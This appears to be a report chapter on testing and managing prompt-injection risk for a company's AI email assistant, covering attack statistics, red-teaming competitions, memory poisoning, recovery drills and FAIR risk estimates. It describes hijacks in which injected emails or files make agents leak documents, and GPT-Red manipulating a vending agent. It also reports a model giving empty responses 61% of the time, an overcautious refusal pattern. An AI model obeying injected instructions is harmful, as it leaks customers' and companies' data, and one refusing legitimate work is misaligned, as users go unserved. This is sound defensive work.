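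Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100. The formula was therefore fairly accurate for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, presumably because the attack almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded early in others.

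It is therefore safer to measure the success rate after one, ten and more attempts than to calculate the later rates from the first. The company should also report how many of the 30 emails worked at least once. If it can do more runs, testing new emails will usually improve the estimate of the average more than repeating the same ones. Repeats help show how reliable a particular attack is.

Later attempts may also do better because the attacker has learned from the assistant's replies, or worse because the company has blocked the sender.

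### Why fixed tests make a system look safer

CAISI's staff tested agent hijacking, their term for indirect prompt injection against agents, and published the results in January 2025. The agent they tested ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models previously tested with AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one.

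The staff worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on a random selection of workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest attack already in AgentDojo. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system's environment.

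An average success rate can hide the most important results. CAISI's staff looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program, which can enable many other attacks, had a high success rate. The rate for stealing the files was low, but CAISI warns against ignoring this attack because the damage would be great. The email company should likewise keep separate counts for leaked documents, false statements to customers and planted files.

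One model in one set of simulations is limited evidence, but Nasr and colleagues found similar gaps in a much broader study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

| Type of defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
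|---|---|---|
| Marking out text in the prompt, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that try to detect malicious text. Three let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and many of the criminals who write to the email company will be unsophisticated.

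The study shows that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that new attacks will also rarely succeed. Even when a well-designed adaptive test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is secure. The results don't show that every defence is useless, or that real attackers succeed 90 per cent of the time. The researchers had a large computing budget and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also warn against comparing the figures for different defences, because the underlying tests differed.

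Public competitions collect new attacks from more people than one company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early competition, held in March and April 2025, that tested 22 models against direct and indirect attacks. In Gray Swan's later competition on indirect prompt injection, participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

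CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that data from such competitions can help users compare the models they might adopt. The rankings seem more reliable than the exact rates, because participants could concentrate on any model or scenario and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals. For tool-using agents, Dziemian and colleagues give an attack success rate of 4.82 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 4.68 to 4.96. They appear to have calculated this narrow range as if every attempt were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

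People no longer always make better attackers than programs. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human red-teamers as a group succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack other models. On OpenAI's own replica of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the email company will probably rely on skilled people using public tools.

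GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to lower a price, offer a new item far below cost and cancel another customer's order. This supports testing a copy of the email assistant, since attacks that work on the copy may well work on the real system. Criminals who can build a similar assistant could practise in the same way.

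### Developers' results from autumn 2026

Leading developers now report much lower success rates for known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks used in its competitions. It also includes an adaptive coding test in which Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives results for three models with extended reasoning. "Probes" are extra checks for injected instructions in the data an agent reads.

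| Model | Fixed benchmark, within 15 attempts | Shade without probes | Shade with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70%; 31 of 40 | 2.42%; 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the best result of the three models on the fixed benchmark, but Opus 5 resists Shade much better. A company that relied on the benchmark alone could therefore choose the model that is easier to attack. The two tests use different attacks, and the benchmark also covers tool use and graphical interfaces. But even in the benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of only 0.3 per cent within 15 attempts.

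Shade's figures could overstate or understate how well a real attacker would do. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, which would help Shade. But it trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, so an attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1 might do better.

Fixed benchmarks also become harder as their owners add attacks. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The later figure was 4.8 per cent, but by then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the safeguards in the test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

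Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result on the benchmark within 15 attempts, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reported.

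OpenAI uses different tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two results that OpenAI published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, so about 1 indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The email assistant faces indirect attacks, so the figure for direct injections is of little use in assessing it. At the indirect rate, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

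A model trained to resist a particular attacker should score well against that attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and then found that only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded. This is a real improvement, but an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

Competitions now take place several times a year. The November *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan rounds in April, June, July and August. Beam's developer, Reflection, is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty for prompt injection attacks on production agents, including the software around the models. The results should be more relevant to companies that deploy agents than tests of a model alone, but they still won't cover a particular company's documents or permissions.

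### Errors that spoil the results

Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can distort a low success rate. In the adaptive test of the email assistant, 282 attempts failed. If a judge wrongly counted 2 per cent of those as leaks, it would add about six false successes and raise the reported rate from 6 to 8 per cent. Automated attackers make this problem worse because they may find harmless text that the judge wrongly counts as a success. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

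Where possible, a program should check what the agent did. In most scenarios, Gray Swan used programs to check whether the agents had taken the harmful action. It used a language model to grade their replies. At the email company, a program can search the outgoing mail for unique phrases from the dummy documents. The search would miss a translated or paraphrased document, but with only 300 attempts, a person can read every message the assistant sent.

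Running each attack only once is another common mistake. An email that works 60 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of failing in a single run, and testers might then discard it as harmless. When CAISI's staff ran each of the five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. It is also a mistake to dismiss a leak because it doesn't happen again, since a real attacker needs only one success. Many successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

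Testing a model without its tools can understate or overstate the risk. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Testing the model alone could also exaggerate the danger to the email company, because it would leave out any rule in the mail tool that stops documents from being sent outside the company. The company should therefore test the complete assistant.

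Testers also need to confirm which system they are testing. In the benchmark test of Fable 5.1, safety filters sent about 23 per cent of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. The success rates were similar for both models, but testers needed a record of which model answered to know this. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled some results in earlier system cards. A default setting had changed, so runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning.

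A defence can also look good because the assistant does very little. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. An empty response may be reasonable when an email contains only an attack, but if the email also contains a genuine question, the customer gets no answer.

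OpenAI makes the same point about models that refuse more requests, and it tested whether its more resistant models still did legitimate work. The email company can run the same check with its routine emails. Suppose a new filter cut the attack success rate from 6 to 1 per cent but also stopped the assistant from answering one in ten legitimate emails. If nearly all the mail is legitimate, staff would have to answer about 300 more emails by hand each day.

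## Testing detection, containment and recovery

A test of resistance ends when an attack works, so it doesn't measure the harm that follows. That harm depends on how soon someone notices the attack and what the assistant can reach in the meantime. Adaptive attacks on version 1.0 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, so the company should expect some to succeed and should test what happens next.

### What carries over from conventional practice

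Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, assume that attackers will breach an organisation's defences and stay in its systems. Their guide, NIST's SP 800-160 Volume 2, sets four goals:

| Goal | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Stay prepared for attacks and failures | A plan names who can disconnect the mail tool, at any hour |
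| Withstand | Continue essential functions despite them | Staff answer customers by hand |
| Recover | Restore functions during and after them | The assistant returns with a document store that the company has checked |
| Adapt | Change functions and systems as threats and technology change | The company takes away access that the assistant turned out not to need |

Ross and colleagues point out that an organisation can withstand an attack without detecting it. This matters for language models because a successful attack can look like ordinary work. If the search tool can't open confidential documents, those documents stay safe even if nobody learns that an email fooled the model.

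*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) organizes incident handling around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Three of them, Govern, Identify and Protect, cover preparation. Under Detect, staff look for signs of an attack and decide whether to declare an incident. Under Respond, they investigate, contain the attack so that it can't spread, and eradicate it by removing what the attackers left behind and closing off how they got in. Under Recover, they restore systems and confirm that everything works normally.

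Most of this applies to the email assistant unchanged. The company still has to put someone in charge of each incident, preserve evidence, notify the people affected and check backups before using them. It must also still choose between stopping an attacker at once and watching for a while to learn more. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating incidents involving agents as standard security events, with steps such as isolating the agent and replacing its credentials. An ordinary continuity exercise is enough to test how the company handles an outage at the model provider.

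The investigation needs more adaptation, because the attacker's text could be in many places. For a hidden compromise that waits for a trigger, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first revoking the agent's credentials and blocking outgoing connections, which works even when nobody knows where the problem is. Investigators should then record the exact state of the model, prompts, tool definitions, memory and search indexes, since comparing only the model's parameters could miss the cause. For the company, this means disconnecting the mail tool before investigating the model.

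### Six measures of resilience

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share stopped before harm | Successful attacks that staff or software stop before the harm occurs, divided by all successful attacks |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until someone recognises the attack |
| Time to contain | From the first harmful action until the attacker can do no more |
| Extent of access | What the attacker reached before containment |
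| Useful function kept | Share of normal work that the system and staff still complete during the incident |
| Time to restore a trusted state | From containment until the full service is back and has passed its checks |

*SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, measures time to contain from the start of the incident. If a company measured from the first alert instead, it could report a containment time of five minutes for an attack that had gone unnoticed for a week. Companies should also report the longest times along with the medians, and count undetected attacks separately.

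A loss of useful function has both a depth and a duration. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that manage congestion in power grids, plots the performance of a disturbed system alongside that of an undisturbed one and measures the area between the curves. For the email company, the area would be the number of emails that go unanswered. A complete stop for one day and half service for two days would each leave 3,000 emails unanswered, but customers might find the complete stop much worse, so the company should also record how the loss was spread over time.

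Database operators set two targets in advance that also suit AI systems. The recovery time objective is how long restoration may take, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing. If the company restores Monday's copy of the document store on Wednesday, it removes the attacker's file but also loses two days of contracts.

### Starting from a successful attack

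To measure its response, the company stages 20 compromises of version 1.0. The testers insert the tool calls that the model would make if a malicious email had fooled it, so every run tests the response. With real attacks, which succeed 6 per cent of the time, they would need more than 300 attempts to get 20 compromises.

Fifteen of the runs imitate an attack by outside email and five imitate a planted file. In each run, a script opens a confidential dummy document, sends it to an outside address, and moves on to the next document until someone stops it. The earlier tests delivered the assistant's messages straight to a test mailbox, but this copy of the assistant is connected to the company's mail server and monitoring software. The server holds messages for ten minutes if the company has never written to the address. The monitoring software alerts the security staff when the assistant opens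 a confidential document and then writes to an outsider. Employees sometimes have good reasons to request this, so a person has to judge each alert. The staff know that the exercise will take place this month, but not when.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stopped before any document left | 14 of 20 (70%; 95 per cent range about 48% to 85%) |
| Time to detect | Median 3 minutes; longest 9 hours |
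| Time to contain | Median 7 minutes; longest just over 9 hours |
| Extent of access | Median 12 confidential documents; most 500 |
| Useful function kept | Usable drafts for 30 of 50 routine emails, without tools |
| Time to restore a trusted state | 5 hours, in one rehearsal |

The range around the 70 per cent figure, calculated with the Wilson formula, is wide because the testers tried only 20 compromises. If 56 of 80 had been stopped, the range would narrow to about 59 to 79 per cent. Neither range accounts for the testers' choice of compromises. Real attackers may behave differently from the script, for instance by taking one document and stopping.

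In four of the six leaks, the alert came at night or on a weekend and nobody answered it within ten minutes. In the other two, the script wrote to an existing supplier. The server doesn't hold messages to existing suppliers, although an attacker might have taken over a supplier's account. Staff stopped 11 of the 12 compromises during office hours but only 3 of the 8 outside them. The longest compromise ran overnight, long enough for the script to open all 500 confidential documents. A better model would not have helped in any of the 20 runs, because the exercise assumes that the model has already failed.

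### Permissions, approval and a fallback mode

The team then repeats the same 20 compromises with one change at a time.

| Change to version 1.0 | Stopped | Remaining leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | Four unanswered alerts and two messages to a known supplier |
| The search tool excludes confidential documents when an outside email triggers the search | 19 of 20 | One that began with a planted file |
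| An employee approves every outgoing message | 18 of 20 | Two that a reviewer approved by mistake |
| Every alert switches the assistant to a fallback mode without tools | 18 of 20 | Two messages to a known supplier, which had already left |

Twenty runs are too few to rank the three changes, but the company can rely on some more than others. The search tool limit and the automatic switch are fixed rules, while approval depends on people. Reviewers who see 20 messages in a quiet hour may do much worse with hundreds on a Monday morning, so the company should measure their error rate under a normal workload.

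The limited permissions also reduce the harm from attacks that nobody notices. They do not protect against attacks with other goals, such as getting the assistant to send customers false information, which does not require access to confidential documents.

In the fallback mode, the model can read an email and draft a reply for an employee, but it can't search documents or send anything. It produced usable drafts for 30 of 50 routine emails, compared with 47 when the tools were on. A malicious email can still influence a draft, so employees have to read drafts critically. The testers should also confirm that the switch cancels the tools' credentials, because a model under an attacker's control could ignore an instruction to stop using its tools.

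The company now loses some service with each false alarm. Before making the switch automatic, it should run the monitoring software on a few weeks of ordinary mail and count how often a false alarm would have cut off the assistant's tools.

### Finding the cause

Staff can't clean up properly after an attack until they know where the malicious instruction came from, and ordinary logs can mislead them. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 failures caused by poisoned memory. A method that relied on the logs attributed all 64 to the model, because the planted text read like legitimate policy and no classifier had raised an alarm. In one case, the agent's recorded reasoning explicitly cited the planted rule, but none of the safety classifiers received that record.

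An organisation that trusted such a diagnosis would retrain or replace its model and leave the poison in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning and recommends that incident records include the state and source behind the agent's action.

The company can test its investigators by staging leaks with different causes, such as an email, a planted file and an altered system prompt. An investigator who doesn't know the cause receives only the logs. The company records how often the investigator identifies the right cause and how long this takes.

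Investigators can check a diagnosis by removing the suspected text and replaying the events, but one replay without a leak is weak evidence. If the attack works 60 per cent of the time and the investigator has removed the wrong text, there is still about a 1 in 100 chance that five replays will all show no leak. If the attack works only 10 per cent of the time, it takes 29 replays without a leak to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

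### Data that survives a restart

Restarting the assistant clears the text the model is working on, but a malicious brochure in the document store will still be there for the next search. The assistant keeps no memory between emails, but many other agents save notes about users and past tasks. Most experiments on this kind of recovery have used agents that save such notes.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model on 310 cases. In the paper's opening example, a supplier's PDF contains a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. An agent that saves the instruction without the date may later send money to the wrong account. Across all combinations, malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3 per cent.

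Chen and colleagues then had the agents repair the poisoned memories. A repair counted only if the malicious content was gone and every required legitimate memory remained, and 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases met this standard. They checked the memory itself rather than relying on an agent's claim to have deleted something. They used the same general clean-up request in every case, so a more specific request from someone who knew what to look for might get better results. The repair rate differed by as much as 41.3 percentage points between memory systems.

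Several quick remedies leave the problem in place:

- **Correcting the agent in conversation.** *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a correction and then relapse when it retrieves the stored instruction again.
- **Waiting for new data to displace the old.** In *MemPoison* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in memory, the attack still had a high success rate after up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation.
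- **Deleting only the original record.** *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out that summaries, plans and cached data derived from the record remain.
- **Rolling back the conversation.** *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that the model may still draw on cached data from the part that the operator removed.

Marking a record as invalid may not work either. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher in every scenario, and agents using these two systems chose the unsafe action over 40 per cent of the time. No attacker was involved, so checking where a record came from would not have caught the problem. The company needs to check whether a record is still in force when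 the agent reads it.

Knowing where a record came from does help against planted text. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, put 30 poisoned entries into a memory store and compared seven ways to clean it. The score combines three shares, each between 0 and 1:

score = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored 0. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source while leaving the rest of the store intact, so Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the best-scoring software, and 30 entries is a small sample, but the gap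 between 0.64 and 0.036 is very large.

The email company should therefore record who wrote each document and how it entered the store. To test recovery, one tester adds ten malicious files to a copy of the store, including two genuine-looking contracts with an extra paragraph. A second team, told only that a leak has occurred, cleans the store and rebuilds the search index. The tester then repeats the employee requests that had caused leaks, often enough to rule out luck, and checks that the legitimate documents are still there. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a similar test, which deletes the poison, runs the search again and checks whether the agent's behaviour returns to normal.

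### Poisoned training data and restored models

If the training data is poisoned, neither reinstalling the model nor retraining it on the same data will remove the problem. The company can't test recovery from this for the model it rents, but suppose it also trains its own spam filter on messages that employees have sorted. A tester could copy the data, add 50 junk emails that contain an unusual phrase, label them harmless and train a filter on the result. The response team, which doesn't know the phrase, would have to find and remove the bad records and retrain the filter. The tester would then send new junk emails with the phrase to check that the filter catches them, and ordinary mail to check that it still gets through.

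For the rented model, the company can at least test continuity by rehearsing a switch to another release and timing it. If the provider trained both releases on the same data, both may contain the same backdoor, so the entry for that threat stays "unknown".

If an organisation goes back to an older model, that model may follow malicious emails that its successor had learned to ignore, and attackers can easily send those emails again. Restoring an old copy of the system prompt or the mail tool's settings can undo a fix in the same way. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to fix the root causes of an incident before putting a restored system back into use.

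The company should therefore keep every attack that has worked, including the emails behind the 18 leaks in the adaptive test, and run them against the restored assistant before reconnecting its tools. A customer can use the same method to check a repair that the provider makes on its own servers, such as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that operators should restore an agent's access to networks and messaging in stages. The company could restore search first and keep human approval for outgoing mail until the assistant has passed its checks.

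### Published measurements

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, measured detection and repair in three kinds of agent. Their software makes an agent check for specific kinds of incident after it uses a tool, such as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. If the agent finds one, it follows written instructions to contain and repair the damage, then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The totals below combine their results for each type of risk.

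| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that could be undone | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Acts in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Operates a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

These are good results, but for the agent that writes code, 18 of the 25 types of incident could not be undone. One of them was posting sensitive files online, which closely resembles the email assistant's leak. A seven-second check that runs after the action would be too late to stop an email from leaving, so the company would need to combine it with a delay on outgoing mail.

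Xiao and colleagues wrote the detection rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, which probably raised the detection rates. When a language model wrote the rules, detection rates ranged from about 85 to 96 per cent. The software raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. In two of the settings, the checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

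*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured how much effort agents in physical tasks needed to recover from disturbances. This effort averaged 11.6 in undisturbed runs and 36.3 in disturbed ones. Performance declined gradually as disturbances became more severe, which a simple count of failures would not have shown.

Reports of real incidents are harder to turn into rates. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares preliminary accounts of incidents connected with tests of AI systems' hacking abilities. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, obtained credentials and moved between internal clusters. The response included containing the intrusion and using AI to help investigate it. Anthropic found three incidents only when it reviewed past evaluations. Even a leading developer can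 miss an incident while it is happening, but a handful of cases isn't enough to estimate how often this occurs.

Tests of recovery are much rarer than tests of resistance. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counted only 27 works on recovery among 435. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after data became corrupted, how much data the system lost, or how much time and computing power recovery took. Chen and colleagues compared 12 earlier evaluations of attacks on agents' memory. All 12 tested at least part of an attack, but nine did not test repair and the other three tested it only partly. The email company can therefore compare its 6 per cent attack success rate with many published rates, but it will have almost nothing to compare with its 70 per cent until it runs its next exercise.

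## Turning test results into a risk estimate and a decision

In tests of version 1.0 of the email assistant, adaptive attacks caused a leak in 6 per cent of attempts, and in the response exercise, staff and software stopped 70 per cent of compromises before any document left. The head of IT still has to decide whether the assistant may keep sending email without approval. That decision depends on the risk, and the tests could not show how often attackers will try or what a leak would cost.

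Severity scores don't account for how often attacks happen or how much a successful one costs. The assistant's CVSS score of 8.6 and AIVSS score of 9.3 would be the same at a company that criminals attack five times a year as at one they attack 500 times. An attack success rate has the same limitation. Identical assistants will have the same success rate at a company where a leak costs $2,000 and at one where it costs $2 million, but only the second company has a serious problem.

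### Likelihood-and-impact grids

Many companies combine likelihood and impact in a grid called a risk matrix. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (NIST SP 800-221; Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One uses only words such as "low" and "high". The other multiplies a number for likelihood by a number for impact and treats results above 0.20 as high and those from 0.06 to 0.20 as moderate.

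The email company might use a grid like this:

| Chance of at least one loss in a year | Loss under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | Over $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

A grid is quick to fill in and needs little data. It can also include harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of customers' trust. Quinn and colleagues consider word-based grades helpful for a first assessment.

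A company that uses the grades to rank risks can put them in the wrong order. On this grid, a 55 per cent chance of losing $60,000 is "High", and a 45 per cent chance of losing $450,000 is "Medium". Yet the second risk costs about $200,000 a year on average, six times as much as the first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes a similar reversal in a fuel leakage example that uses a US military safety standard. More rows and columns would make such errors smaller but not remove them.

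Risk grades also can't be added up. No set number of "Medium" risks equals one "High", so a board that receives a grade for each of 12 systems can't work out the total risk.

### Estimating yearly losses with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces the grades with frequencies and amounts of money. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, one of the two standards that set out the method, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst breaks both down into factors and estimates each factor.

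| FAIR factor | Value for the email assistant | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency: how often someone attacks | 50 attempts a year | Security staff's judgement |
| Vulnerability: the probability that an attempt becomes a loss | 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 | The two tests |
| Loss event frequency | 0.9 losses a year | Calculation |
| Loss magnitude | $200,000 for each loss | Estimate by the finance and legal staff |

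In FAIR, "vulnerability" is a probability, not a weakness in a system.

The whole calculation takes two lines:

50 attempts × 6% that succeed × 30% not stopped = 0.9 losses a year

0.9 × $200,000 = $180,000 a year

The $180,000 is an annual average. If the attempts are independent, the company has about a 40 per cent chance of no loss in a given year, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 23 per cent chance of two or more.

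The company can now compare stopping more of the attacks that succeed with reducing the number that succeed.

| | Losses a year | Average cost a year | Chance of at least one loss | Grade on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 0.9 | $180,000 | 60% | High |
| Stop 90% instead of 70% | 0.3 | $60,000 | 26% | Medium |
| Halve attack success to 3% | 0.45 | $90,000 | 36% | Medium |

Going from 70 to 90 per cent cuts the share of successful attacks that do harm from 30 to 10 per cent, a two-thirds reduction, which is a bigger improvement than halving the success rate. The grid gives both improvements the same grade, so the head of IT couldn't use it to choose between them.

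### The number of attempts is the weakest input

Analysts who follow The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, the companion standard, enter a range for each factor instead of a single value. Software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as in CORTEX, varying all the inputs at random to produce a spread of results. Before running the simulation, the company can vary one input at a time and keep the others fixed.

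| Input | Range | Losses a year | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share stopped (70%) | 48.1% to 85.5% | 0.44 to 1.56 | About $90,000 to $310,000 |
| Attack success rate (6%) | 3.8% to 9.3% | 0.57 to 1.40 | About $110,000 to $280,000 |
| Attempts a year (50) | 5 to 500 | 0.09 to 9 | $18,000 to $1.8 million |

The first two ranges are the 95 per cent ranges from the tests. The third is the judgement of the security staff, who would be surprised by fewer than 5 attempts or more than 500. If all three inputs vary independently, with a bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale, the result runs from about 0.08 to 10 losses a year. Because the third range is so wide, knowing both tested rates exactly would narrow the result only to between 0.09 and 9. Staging more compromises would therefore do little to narrow the estimate, although it would still help the company improve its response.

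Real attempts are hard to count. The company receives about 1.1 million outside emails a year, so 50 attempts would be one email in 22,000. If staff read 1,000 emails chosen at random and found no hidden instructions, they could conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 3,300 attempts a year. To lower that limit to 500, they would have to read about 6,600 emails and find none. A program could scan every email, but it would count only the kinds of attack it recognises, so its total would be a minimum.

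The attackers' skill matters as well as their number. The 6 per cent came from testers who knew the system prompt and the defences. If 40 of the 50 attempts reuse published attacks, which never worked in the fixed test, and only 10 come from people as capable as the testers, the estimate falls to 0.18 losses, or $36,000, a year.

The cost of a loss is also uncertain, and the average can mislead. If 19 leaks in 20 cost $100,000 each and the twentieth exposes the acquisition plans and costs $2.1 million, the average is $200,000, although no leak costs that amount. Quinn and colleagues also warn against leaving out secondary losses, such as contract penalties or lost customers. FAIR measures the loss to whoever owns the asset or is accountable for it, so harm to a business partner named in a leaked document counts only to the extent that the company pays for it. The company should record such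 harm separately.

Under The Open Group's rule, a result can have no more significant digits than its least precise input. The company should therefore report "about $200,000 a year" and keep the $180,000 figure in its working papers.

### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate this uncertain can still settle some questions. Each attempt costs the company an average of $3,600 (0.018 × $200,000). Suppose changes costing $40,000 a year would stop two-thirds of successful attacks. The average cost would fall to $1,200, saving $2,400 per attempt, so the changes would pay for themselves if there were at least 17 attempts a year. The security staff therefore need to judge only whether to expect that many, which is much easier than estimating the exact number.

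The same method works for the company's risk tolerance. If the board tolerates an average loss of up to $100,000 a year from one system, version 1.0 is within that limit only up to 27 attempts a year. With 90 per cent stopped, the maximum would rise to 83 attempts, and if the company halved the attack success rate instead, it would rise to 55.

Under MANAGE, the company can accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk. At 50 attempts a year, version 1.0 exceeds the tolerance, so the head of IT can't simply accept the risk. Insurance could pay for some of the cost but wouldn't bring the documents back. Permanently disconnecting the mail tool would avoid the risk but remove most of the assistant's benefits, which leaves mitigation as the remaining option.

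The automatic switch to the fallback mode and the limit on the search tool each stopped at least 18 of the 20 staged compromises. The company decides to introduce both, but because nobody has tested them together, it assumes that the combination will stop only 90 per cent of compromises.

### The risk register entry

A risk register is the list in which an organisation records its risks and what it is doing about them. The template from Quinn and colleagues has fields for the description, likelihood, impact, response, cost, owner and status, among others. It has none for evidence or for the conditions that would reopen the decision, and an AI system needs both. The company's entry could look like this:

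| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | If an outside email contains hidden instructions, the assistant may send confidential documents to an outsider |
| System | Email assistant 1.0, with the model release, prompt, tools and permissions listed in the test report |
| Owner | Head of IT |
| Evidence | Measured: 18 leaks in 300 adaptive attempts; 14 of 20 staged compromises stopped. Estimated: 50 attempts a year; $200,000 for each loss |
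| Residual risk now | 0.9 losses, or about $180,000 a year; $18,000 to $1.8 million for 5 to 500 attempts |
| Risk tolerance | $100,000 a year |
| Decision | Mitigate. By 15 January 2027, make the switch to the fallback mode automatic, and keep confidential documents out of searches that outside emails trigger. Until then, an employee approves every reply that draws on internal documents |
| Cost of response | $40,000 a year |
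| Residual risk expected | 0.3 losses, or $60,000 a year, if a new exercise confirms that at least 90% are stopped |
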